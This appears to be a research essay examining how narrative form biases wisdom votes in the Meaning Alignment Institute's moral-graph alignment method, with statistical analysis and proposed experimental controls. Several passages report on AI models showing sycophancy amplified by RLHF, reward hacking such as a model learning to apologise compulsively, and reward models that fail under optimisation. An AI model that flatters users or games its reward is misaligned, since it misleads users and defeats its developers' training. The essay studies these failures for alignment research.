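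All these theorems assume that a right answer exists independently of the vote. This assumption is controversial for moral questions, though it doesn't require moral facts to exist independently of people. A standard that a society had already settled on would be enough. Defining the wiser value as whichever one voters choose after reading the story wouldn't work, because then no story could mislead them.

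### A story worth twenty percentage points

Suppose two values are equally wise and voters would split evenly without a story, but the story form raises the share who answer "wiser" to 70%. The table shows how often more than half the voters would then answer "wiser", which is enough to draw an edge under the trial paper's rule.

| Voters | Without the story's influence | With it |
|---:|---:|---:|
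| 5 | 50% | 84% |
| 20 | 41% | 95% |
| 100 | 46% | over 99.9% |

No edge belongs between these two values, so every edge in the table is a mistake. (The middle column falls below 50% because an even number of voters can tie.) Without the story's influence, the mistakes could favour either value by chance, but with it, nearly all of them favour the value at the end of the story, and adding voters makes them more likely. Fifteen voters, the most that the average edge in the trial could have had, would also draw the false edge 95% of the time.

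A stricter voting rule mainly reduces the number of edges that appear by chance. If an edge needed two-thirds of the vote, 20 uninfluenced voters would draw it only 6% of the time, but 20 influenced voters would still draw it 61% of the time, and 100 influenced voters about 78%. The same influence could also reverse a real preference. If only 31% of voters would have chosen the later value without the story, adding 20 points would raise its share to 51%, a majority.

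Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful or distressing work may change which chatbot answers paid raters prefer. Changes in random directions would mostly average out, but changes in the same direction would remain, even if the raters were independent of one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. The same arithmetic also applies to a story form that always favours the later value.

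Some stories will also be more persuasive than others, which makes the votes on each story correlated. If any two votes on a story have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ votes is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, fifteen voters are worth about four, and no number of voters is worth more than five.

### What the trial's agreement can show

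The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only two of its 71 pairs of values because voters disagreed about the direction. Real agreement about which values are wiser would produce a result like this, but so would a direction effect shared by the voters.

Suppose the values in all 71 pairs were equally wise, but each story led 70% of readers to answer "wiser", 20% to call the two values unrelated and 10% to say the person had become less wise. If fifteen people voted on each pair, and the team dropped a pair when at least a third of them wanted to reverse the arrow, it would drop about one of the 71 pairs. The separate test for scattered answers might remove more, but the published count of two covers only disagreements about direction.

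The low count shows that readers rarely split into opposing camps over a story, which is informative when the subject is abortion and the sample includes both Republicans and Democrats. But we can't tell from the count whether they agreed because of the values or the story.

Participants' later endorsement of the graph is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the same figure is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. Someone can think their value lost fairly without believing the winner is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues also cite this endorsement as evidence that people could check moral reasoning by a more capable AI, but that argument holds only if the appendix's description is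 correct.

Participants answered this question after learning how others had voted. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information matters. They gave 2,159 people two dilemmas each from a Reddit forum, on subjects such as family disputes and money. Each person judged whether the poster was at fault and rated their own confidence. Some then saw what share of the forum's users had agreed with them, some saw how certain each side was, some saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the same dilemma again.

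In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. Among participants who saw how the forum's users had divided, but no arguments, 15.9% of judgments weakened. The figure was 27.3% for those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Chen and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether the revised judgments were better.

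An effect of this size would explain only a little of the trial's 89%. Suppose 85% of participants would have accepted their value's position without seeing any votes. If seeing the votes changed the minds of 27% of the rest, the total would reach 89%. The 27% is a generous estimate, because many judgments in the experiment may have only become less confident, not reversed. Most of the endorsement must have come from something else, such as real agreement, a low standard for calling a position fair, or the three stories participants had already read.

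Social influence would be a bigger danger if voters could see a running total before they voted. A persuasive story might sway the first few voters, and later voters would then respond to both the story and the count. Their votes would no longer be independent, even among people who read the same story.

### How one false edge changes the winner

Klingefjord and colleagues chose the winning values for each context with PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, especially pages that rank highly themselves. In a moral graph, arrows replace links, so a value gains most from being judged wiser than a highly ranked value.

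Each value starts with one point and receives 85% of the score of any value whose arrow points to it. A value with several outgoing arrows divides that 85% among them. If $x_v$ is the score of value $v$, and $k_u$ is the number of arrows leaving value $u$, then

$$x_v = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{x_u}{k_u}$$

Dividing each score by the total gives the value's share. The 85% is the customary setting.

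Take five possible values for advising the parent whose son won't do his homework: discipline, rewards, supervision, curiosity and independence. Suppose voters rightly judge curiosity wiser than discipline and rewards, and independence wiser than supervision. Curiosity scores $1 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.7$, independence scores $1 + 0.85 = 1.85$, and the other three score 1 each. Curiosity wins with 36% of the total.

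Suppose that curiosity and independence are equally wise, but a language model writes a story about someone who moves from curiosity to independence. As in the earlier example, the story has a 95% chance of creating an edge because of its form. Independence receives 85% of curiosity's 2.7 points, which raises its score to 4.145. The last column shows the result if the person in the story moves from independence to curiosity instead.

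| Value | No edge between the top two | Curiosity → independence | Independence → curiosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Curiosity | 36% | 27% | 47% |
| Independence | 25% | 42% | 20% |
| Each of the other three | 13% | 10% | 11% |

In the middle case, curiosity and independence each have two arrows pointing to them, so a simple count would be a tie. PageRank puts independence well ahead because it also passes on to independence the support that curiosity won against discipline and rewards, even though the voters who gave that support may never have considered independence. The winner therefore depends on which way the model happened to write one story.

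Some false edges do less damage. A false edge between discipline and rewards, for example, would leave curiosity in first place. The error rate for the whole graph is therefore a poor measure of how many of its winners are wrong.

The Meaning Alignment Institute defended this kind of inheritance before the trial. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, Alice's vote can count for Carla's value too, because Alice has treated Betty as a good judge. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for a referral and following the chain, instead of holding a vote. But Alice endorsed Betty's value after reading a story, and she may know nothing about Betty's judgment. The institute's plan included a setting for how far to follow such chains. A cautious setting would keep a false edge from spreading very far,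 but it would also miss some of the wisdom the method is meant to find.

The trial offers one piece of evidence in favour of PageRank. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among participants who had considered or had an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as the team added votes, but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They may be right, but the value would also rise if GPT-4 tended to write stories that ended with it, and one value isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

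### Is "wiser than" transitive?

A relation is transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, as "taller than" does. PageRank treats "wiser than" as transitive too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, say that it seems to hold for at least one "step", and call for more research. They cite participants' endorsement of their value's position as evidence. But participants saw only their own value and its immediate neighbours, so their answers provide little evidence about longer chains.

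Their definition of wisdom gives a reason for doubt. A new value can be wiser because it clarifies what really mattered about the old one, but what matters can change from step to step. Someone might leave discipline for curiosity because curiosity leads to greater achievement, then leave curiosity for play because they loved curiosity for the enjoyment. Each step sounds reasonable, but by the end the achievement that made discipline worthwhile is gone, and a voter asked to compare play directly with discipline might well reject the move.

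Adding up votes can also produce a cycle, even when each voter is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Endriss and Grandi, in *Collective Rationality in Graph Aggregation*, study which properties of individual graphs carry over to a combined one, and prove an impossibility theorem covering a wide range of properties. Cycles are harder to notice in a moral graph because each participant votes on only three stories, so different people may judge different links in a chain.

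The institute planned to treat loops as a warning that groups were fighting over power instead of looking for wisdom, and proposed removing the edges involved. But a storyteller that orders values consistently can prevent loops even where people have a real conflict. And if a false edge completes a loop, removing every edge in it discards good judgments along with the bad one.

### From graph to model

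Klingefjord and colleagues propose two ways to train a model on the finished graph. In the first, a language model identifies the moral context of a user's question and retrieves the highest-ranking value for that context. People or another model then rate possible answers by how well they follow that value. In the second, developers generate an answer for every value that applies and rank the answers by their values' positions in the graph. They then use these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is.

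In the five-value example, the false edge in favour of independence would make the retrieval method pick independence every time, so all its training for that context would aim at independence instead of curiosity. The ranking method would get the comparison between curiosity and independence wrong but keep the six comparisons between those two and the values below them. However, it would also train on mistakes lower in the graph, which the retrieval method ignores unless they change the winner.

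Nobody appears to have published a model trained on the trial's votes. Klingefjord and colleagues show a sample conversation that draws on the graph, but they produced it by giving GPT-4 the relevant values cards in a prompt. They wrote in 2024 that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph, which the Meaning Alignment Institute described as synthetic in its list of research projects. In the grant proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset, an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers. The final report on the grant gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

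The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its model card, the developers trained a small Llama model from Meta on synthetic conversations. They used a chain of prompts to identify what deserved attention in each user's situation and to write an answer accordingly. The card mentions neither human votes nor a moral graph, reports no evaluation, and says that no paper accompanies the model. It therefore provides no evidence on whether training on wisdom votes makes a model wiser, or on how bias in those votes would affect the model.

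### How training enlarges a flaw

Research on reward models gives some idea of what to expect. A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and training favours answers that score well on it. People may prefer those answers, or the reward model may overrate them. When training favours overrated answers and real quality declines, researchers call it over-optimisation.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They consider training that raises the reward $r$ while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it changes the original probability $\pi_0$ of each answer $y$ to

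$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. A bad habit becomes more common if answers that show it are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In their computational experiments, such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they considered.

To apply the formula to the story that added 20 points, suppose a model recommends curiosity and independence equally often, the two are equally good, and a reward model treats the 70% vote as a preference for independence. In the standard model of such comparisons, independence gets a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. After training, the model recommends independence 70% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 84% if it is 2 and 98.6% if it is 5. Without the story's influence, the two rewards would be equal and the model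 would keep recommending both values equally often, however strong the training.

A moral graph makes this worse in one respect, because its edges don't record the size of the majority. A value that won 51% of the vote and one that won 99% can produce identical edges. The graph therefore turns a moderate bias into a firm ranking before training begins.

Shapira and colleagues can counteract sycophancy by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. This works because researchers can identify agreement. It is much harder to tell which values in a moral graph hold their position because of a persuasive story.

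Reward models can also learn to reward features that nobody intended. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The model being trained on those scores learned to apologise, and kept doing so until the training collapsed. Anyone reading the answers could see that something was wrong. It would be harder to notice that a model had learned to favour independence over curiosity for no good reason, because its advice would still sound sensible.

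Checking a reward model's accuracy before training may not reveal the problem. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models that judge robots from images, notes that accuracy at ranking examples is an imperfect guide to what happens after optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before they answer do better than simpler ones on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once another model trains against them.

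Klingefjord and colleagues expect moral graphs to be less vulnerable to over-optimisation. Each value applies only in its own context, so a model is unlikely to pursue one value everywhere, and they think values cards are closer to what people really care about than goals or preferences are. They accept that over-optimisation could still happen within a context. A commenter on *new paper on aligning ai with human values* doubted that the format of the values offers much protection. The commenter thought it was safer that a language model grounded in ordinary human writing can follow the values mildly, without anyone optimising hard for high ratings. That describes prompting a model with the cards better than training one against a reward.

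Collecting new votes after training would help only if they were free of the old bias. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which users point out cases that the trained model handles badly and their suggestions update the graph, which then produces a better model. If the trained model also wrote the next round of transition stories, it could favour the values that had won with the help of earlier stories, and voters might then widen those values' lead.

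## Controls that would make wisdom votes trustworthy

Researchers can measure how much a transition story's direction adds to the vote by showing the original to one group of voters and a reversed version to another. If both groups say the narrator became wiser equally often, the votes give no reason to rank either value above the other, however large the majorities are.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this with transition stories. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value might have to be "a stepwise, demonstrable improvement" on an old one. Reversing the story would be a natural way to test that. Most evidence on such controls comes from research on how AI models and people choose between two options.

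### What a reversed story measures

The earlier calculation treated the pull toward the later value as a fixed number of percentage points. That assumption fails near the top of the scale, because a story with 95% of the vote can't gain another 15 points. Statisticians usually avoid the problem by using log-odds. The log-odds of a share $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for 50%, 1.39 for 80% and −1.39 for 20%.

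Let $v$ be how much wiser voters consider B than A, and let $d$ be the pull of the story form. If $L$ is the log-odds of a "wiser" vote, then

$$L(A \to B) = d + v, \qquad L(B \to A) = d - v$$

so $v$ is half the difference between the two, and $d$ is half their sum.

Suppose 80% of voters say that a person who moved from A to B became wiser, and 60% say the same of a person who moved from B to A. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so $v$, half their difference, is about 0.49, and $d$, half their sum, is about 0.90. Without the story's pull toward the later value, support for B would be about 62%. If 75% of voters say the person became wiser in both directions, $v$ is zero and the graph should have no edge between A and B.

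| "Wiser", A to B | "Wiser", B to A | $v$ | $d$ | Support for B without the pull | Support for B if votes are averaged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 60% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 62% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 1.10 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 71% | 70% |
| 95% | 85% | 0.60 | 2.34 | 65% | 55% |

The last column uses a simpler method, which takes the average of B's share in the two votes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show why this understates the difference. They studied AI models that judge which of two answers is better and tend to favour a particular position on the page. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes the advantage of that position, but it also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. When the answers are nearly equal, the judge's apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about

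$$1 - D^2$$

where $D$ is the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share in which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so only 36% of its sensitivity remains visible. When Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on prompts they had set aside, predicted and observed shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

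The same arithmetic applies to a bias toward the later value. In the bottom row of the table, averaging keeps only about a third of the difference between the values.

It is an open question whether pulls on wisdom votes add up in log-odds. Researchers could check by having a plain writer and a gifted writer each write both stories. The gifted writer should produce a larger $d$, but if log-odds are the right scale, both writers should produce the same $v$. The direction of the edge doesn't depend on the scale, because B comes out ahead whenever the story that ends with B wins more votes than the story that ends with A. For a graph that records only directions, having the second story therefore matters far more than the choice of formula.

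### Reversing the astronomy story

A fair reversal has to resemble the original in everything except direction. This one is constructed for illustration, and no voters have read it:

"I used to believe that curiosity was the key to success. I chased every new interest, followed exciting people and waited for inspiration, but I often ended up scattered and dissatisfied. One evening, after talking with a friend about our interest in astronomy, I decided to learn one constellation a night. My eyes adjusted, my notebook filled up, and within a few weeks I could find my way around the whole night sky. I didn't need to wait for excitement or inspiration because my routine kept me going. This taught me that discipline can lead to more satisfying and lasting personal growth and achievement."

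Like GPT-4's story, it has 35 words about the old value and 78 about the new one. It is also unfair in the same way. The curiosity card doesn't mention waiting for inspiration or feeling scattered, just as the discipline card doesn't mention exhaustion. The method works as long as the two stories are equally unfair, because the unfairness then cancels.

Even a close match between the two stories is imperfect. Curiosity can absorb someone in one evening, but a routine takes weeks to show its benefits, so the narrator of the reversed story needs more time and has a less dramatic moment. That difference comes from the values themselves, and a writer who removed it would hide something voters ought to know.

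### What has to hold for the pull to cancel

The calculation is only right if the pull is equally strong in both directions. If it is $d_1$ for the story that ends with B and $d_2$ for the one that ends with A, half the difference in log-odds is

$$v + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Suppose curiosity and discipline are equally wise, but the curiosity story has a pull of 1.2 and the discipline story a pull of 0.6. Curiosity then appears to have 57% support, and adding voters won't correct the bias. The difference in pull could come from better prose in one story or from readers' belief that people have a good true self.

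Researchers can limit differences in story quality by giving several writers the same instructions for both directions, so that the writers' individual successes and failures average out. A fault that all the writers share would remain. This is safer than having other people rate the writing and then weakening the higher-rated story to match, because people who agree with an ending may also find the story better written. Weakening that story could remove part of a real difference between the values.

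The researchers also need a rule for voters who don't answer "wiser" or "less wise". Imagine that 100 people vote on each of two stories:

| Story | Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated | Unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A to B | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B to A | 45 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

The same votes give quite different results under three plausible rules:

| Treatment of "unrelated" and "unsure" | $d$ | Support for B without the pull |
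|---|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 1.30 | 62% |
| Count each as half a "wiser" vote | 0.80 | 57% |
| Count each as a "no" | 0.10 | 58% |

The values rank in the same order whichever rule is used, but the estimated bias ranges from negligible to enormous. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the votes could therefore report almost any amount of bias.

Statisticians have already studied how to count "no preference" votes. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) uses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities two at a time and could say that they had no preference. Splitting those answers equally between the two universities gave nearly the same scores as a model that treated "no preference" as a separate answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected people's preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbot answers, fits one term for ties and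 another for the order of presentation.

For wisdom votes, "unsure" can reasonably count as half, but "unrelated" shouldn't. A voter who chooses "unrelated" thinks no edge belongs between the two values, and if many voters agree, the pair should be dropped regardless of $v$.

### A crossed experiment

A reversed story measures the total pull without showing where it comes from. To find out, researchers would vary several features independently, so that every version of one feature appears with every version of the others:

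| Feature | Versions | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A to B; B to A | The difference between the values, and the total pull |
| Card position | Old value on the left; old value on the right | The effect of the layout |
| Form | Story; plain list of the same reasons | What the narrative adds |
| Author | Language model; person | The effect of who wrote it |
| Question | "Did this person become wiser?"; "Did this person become less wise?" | The habit of agreeing |

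This makes 32 combinations, but they don't need 32 separate experiments. Half the votes come from stories and half from lists, so every vote contributes to the comparison of forms and also to the other four comparisons.

Comparing stories with lists can provide evidence that stories help voters, as well as evidence that they bias them. If the story form raises the "wiser" vote equally whether the change runs from value A to value B or from B to A, it only biases voters toward the later value. If it instead widens the gap between the two directions, it may be helping voters see which value is wiser, as Klingefjord and colleagues hoped. But the story form might also just suit one value better than the other, so researchers would need to test it on changes whose merits are already clear.

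A list of reasons still reveals that the person changed and is glad about it. That alone could sway voters, as ChatGPT's bare recommendation swayed participants in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues. A smaller group should see only the two cards and one sentence saying that someone moved from one value to the other and is happy with the result.

Asking equally often whether someone became wiser and whether they became less wise separates the story's effect from voters' tendency to agree. That tendency favours the later value under the first wording and counts against it under the second. Reversing the story alone can't separate the two effects, because $d$ includes both.

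Reversing a yes-no question can miss a large bias, as Huang (2026) shows in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang tested ten AI models on twenty moral dilemmas, asking whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the yes-no bias of GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied their meaning and order. The model now showed a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, the largest in the study.

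These were models, and people may not share the habit, but giving some voters neutral labels would take little effort. Another option is to let voters write a sentence about what the person gained or lost. When Huang's models answered dilemmas in their own words, two other models classified the decisions and agreed on 99.3% of them. Voters' sentences would probably be harder to classify, and the model classifying them could have its own biases.

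### How many stories, and how many votes

Collecting more votes on the same few stories soon stops helping. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the margins of error from the dilemmas, and no comparison had more than eighteen of them. Researchers who want to learn about transition stories in general should likewise treat their stories as a random sample of all the stories a writer could have produced.

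Suppose they want to detect a story form that raises the "wiser" vote from 60% for lists to 70%. That is a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations, which lies between the average advantage of stories over equivalent messages and their advantage over no message. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent votes in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

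Votes on the same text aren't independent. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, the requirement grows:

| Votes per text | Texts needed in each form | Votes needed in each form |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 128 | 640 |
| 10 | 99 | 990 |
| 20 | 85 | 1,700 |
| 50 | 77 | 3,850 |

With fewer than about 70 texts in each form, no number of voters would be enough. Ten votes per text seems a sensible compromise and would take about 1,980 votes, or 660 people voting three times each, which is only about a third more people than the 2023 trial recruited. Cattelan stresses that several judgments by one person aren't independent either, so the number needed would be slightly higher. Testing whether the story form matters more for one author than for the other would take about four times as many votes to detect a difference of the same size.

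For a single edge, researchers need about 79 voters on each story to distinguish 80% from 60%. With fifteen on each, the corrected support for B would be 62%, with a margin of error from 42% to 79%. If the pull is strong, with votes of 95% and 85%, researchers need almost three times as many voters to measure $v$ equally well, because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

The later value in a transition story has an advantage like that of a team playing at home. Sports statisticians separate home advantage from a team's ability, and *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents free software that estimates this advantage and can also allow for random variation.

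### Stories that should lose

Reversed stories can't show whether voters would accept a bad change, so the experiment also needs changes that voters should reject. One is the change made by the narrator who gave up honesty for convenience. Another is the trial's own example of a shift in focus, from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, for which the right answer is "unrelated". Researchers could also keep the same values but give a bad reason for the change, such as a narrator who abandons discipline for curiosity because telescopes were on sale. Votes for this story would show how much support a story gets without a good reason.

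Suppose stories about genuine gains win a majority 90% of the time, and four out of twenty stories about losses also win one. The estimated failure rate is 20%, but with only twenty stories the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. If half of all candidate changes are gains, a change that wins a majority has a 67% to 94% chance of being a gain. Narrowing that range would take many more stories about losses.

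It also matters how hard it is to see that a change is a loss. Huang found that the models' biases almost disappeared on dilemmas where the models leaned strongly one way, and were largest where the models were nearly undecided. Voters who reject an obviously foolish change might still accept a subtle loss. But the subtler the loss, the less likely careful judges are to agree that it is one. The judges would have to decide from the values cards and their own discussion before anyone wrote a story, and researchers could use only the changes the judges agreed on.

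### How often people disagree with themselves

Some people will change their votes even when the story stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants faced 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients' left and right positions swapped and their characteristics listed in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

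People departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time in controversial cases across the two studies, compared with at most 1% of the time in uncontroversial cases in the second study. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six repeated choices. Answers were least stable when a person's other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority.

Hurrying doesn't seem to have caused people's less usual answers. In one controversial case, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they gave their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one.

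For that case, the reported averages imply that two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five. In a test on individual voters, the share who change their answer has to exceed this noise. Suppose voters read the astronomy story in the first person and, two weeks later, in the third person, and 32% change their answer. If 20% of a comparison group also change their answer after reading the same version twice, the new narrator accounts for only 12 percentage points. The direction of the changes also matters, because switches that cancel out don't bias an edge.

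Unstable answers are less dangerous than a consistent bias. If every voter departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, a real majority of 60% shrinks to 57%, but an even split stays even. A repeat test can therefore identify pairs that are too close to call, but it will not detect the bias from a story that sways voters the same way every time.

Wisdom votes may be more or less stable than choices between patients. Voters are more likely to recognise a story than a table of patients' characteristics, and they may repeat their old answer just to be consistent. Repeating questions also makes it harder to get complete answers, since only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the second kidney study answered everything.

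### Real people's stories

Using real people's accounts, as Klingefjord and colleagues propose, would remove the invented events, but real stories would be harder to reverse. A researcher can ask a model to write the opposite story, but with real accounts would have to find someone who has lived it, in the same context and between the same two values. The woman who came to oppose abortion as her faith matured may have a counterpart whose faith matured in the other direction, but for narrower pairs, such as discipline and curiosity, the search could take a long time. People who are glad they changed may also be more willing to tell their story than people who regret it.

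A reasonable compromise is to collect real accounts of value changes in both directions and edit them to a common length and style. Editing would reduce differences in eloquence, but using a language model to edit would reintroduce some of its influence.

### Opposing stories side by side

Voters could also read both stories and say which person became wiser, or answer "both" or "neither." Each story pulls voters toward the value its narrator ends up with, so the two pulls should largely cancel. Voters would also see a case for the value each narrator abandoned.

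The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians often use for choices between two things, assigns each item a strength and makes the odds of choosing one over the other equal to the ratio of their strengths. If 80% of voters reading about the narrators separately would call the one who ended with B wiser, and 60% would call the other wiser, the odds are 4 and 1.5. With these odds as strengths, the model predicts that about 73% of voters who choose a narrator would choose the one who ended with B. This prediction would be worth testing, because larger majorities would mean that fewer voters are needed.

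Reading two stories takes longer, and the better-written one keeps its advantage. Researchers would also have to vary which story comes first. Voters who read about two happy converts may just pick the value they like, which the question about wisdom was meant to prevent. The "neither" option is essential because a choice between two things gives only a relative ranking. As Cattelan points out, two people can have identical preferences even though one likes everything on offer and the other likes nothing.

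### Warnings

The simplest control is a sentence telling voters that a language model wrote the story to make the change look good. Evidence that warnings work is mixed. A caution to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning reduced the appeal of rhyme. But labelling a story as fiction made no difference to its effect on readers, and asking philosophers to consider both sides of a dilemma didn't reduce the influence of order or wording.

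Extra reasoning has had mixed results with AI models too. Huang found that maximum reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias toward one position on the page from 0.13 to 0.02 but did not remove its bias toward a particular answer word.

A warning could also appear to work without improving voters' judgment. Suppose it makes them more sceptical of every story, so the "wiser" vote falls by the same amount in both directions. The pull $d$ gets smaller, but a reversed story would have cancelled it anyway, and $v$ is unchanged. A useful warning has to make bad changes lose more votes than good ones, and only an experiment that includes bad changes can test whether it does.

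Researchers also can't rely on voters to report that a story swayed them. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants didn't notice that one chatbot was trying to change their moral judgments. They found it no more convincing than the control chatbot, which hadn't changed their ratings.

### Correcting for style afterwards

Researchers can measure the writing and adjust the votes for it instead of controlling it. Liu and colleagues' model for AI judges estimates the quality of the answers along with the effects of position, length and a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. The evidence for the position adjustment is good. It improved predictions on all four datasets tested, reducing a standard measure of error by 14–23%. On one of them, it moved GPT-4 ahead of an early Claude model, matching the ranking from human votes.

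Style is harder to correct for than position, because researchers can't swap the prose quality of two answers the way they can swap their order. Liu and colleagues describe a case with two model families in which no amount of data can separate a family's quality from the judges' preference for it. Transition stories could have the same problem. If every story that ends with curiosity is vivid and every story that ends with discipline is dull, a statistical model can attribute the extra votes to either the value or the prose. The crossed experiment avoids this by having both vivid and dull writers write stories in both directions.

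Adjusting votes for style can change the results without improving them. Some qualities of style will always go unmeasured, and some of the measured ones help readers understand a good reason. In the French chatbot arena, adjusting for style changed many models' ranks but didn't bring them closer to the results of independent tests of ability.

### Repairing votes already cast

Reversed stories could also help correct an existing moral graph. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how workers rate AI's performance on job tasks, collected some ratings before it randomised the order of the answers. It used the later ratings to estimate the effect of position and adjust the earlier ones.

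For the 2023 trial, researchers could reverse a random sample of the old stories, estimate the average pull and subtract it from every old vote. If the pull were 0.90, as in the first worked example, an old vote of 60% would fall to 38%, and only edges with more than 71% of the vote would survive. This correction would be rough, because it would subtract as much from a weak story as from a strong one, but it would show how much of the graph depends on the pull.

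Checking every edge properly, with 79 voters on each of two stories for each of 100 edges, would take 15,800 votes. That would require about 5,300 people voting three times each, more than ten times the size of the original trial. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute estimated that running the process worldwide on 100 questions instead of three would cost $50,000 for participants and computing, and that plan didn't include reversed stories.

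AI judges might reduce the cost. *DIAL* (2026) uses several of them, corrected for position bias, to get more out of a limited number of human comparisons. Before using this approach for wisdom votes, researchers would have to show that the models respond to transition stories as people do.

Testing could start with the edges that decide which value wins, such as the one between curiosity and independence in the five-value example. Reversing only the stories between the two or three highest-ranked values in each context would take much less work and still catch many of the errors that affect training. It could miss a value that a misleading story had kept out of the top few.
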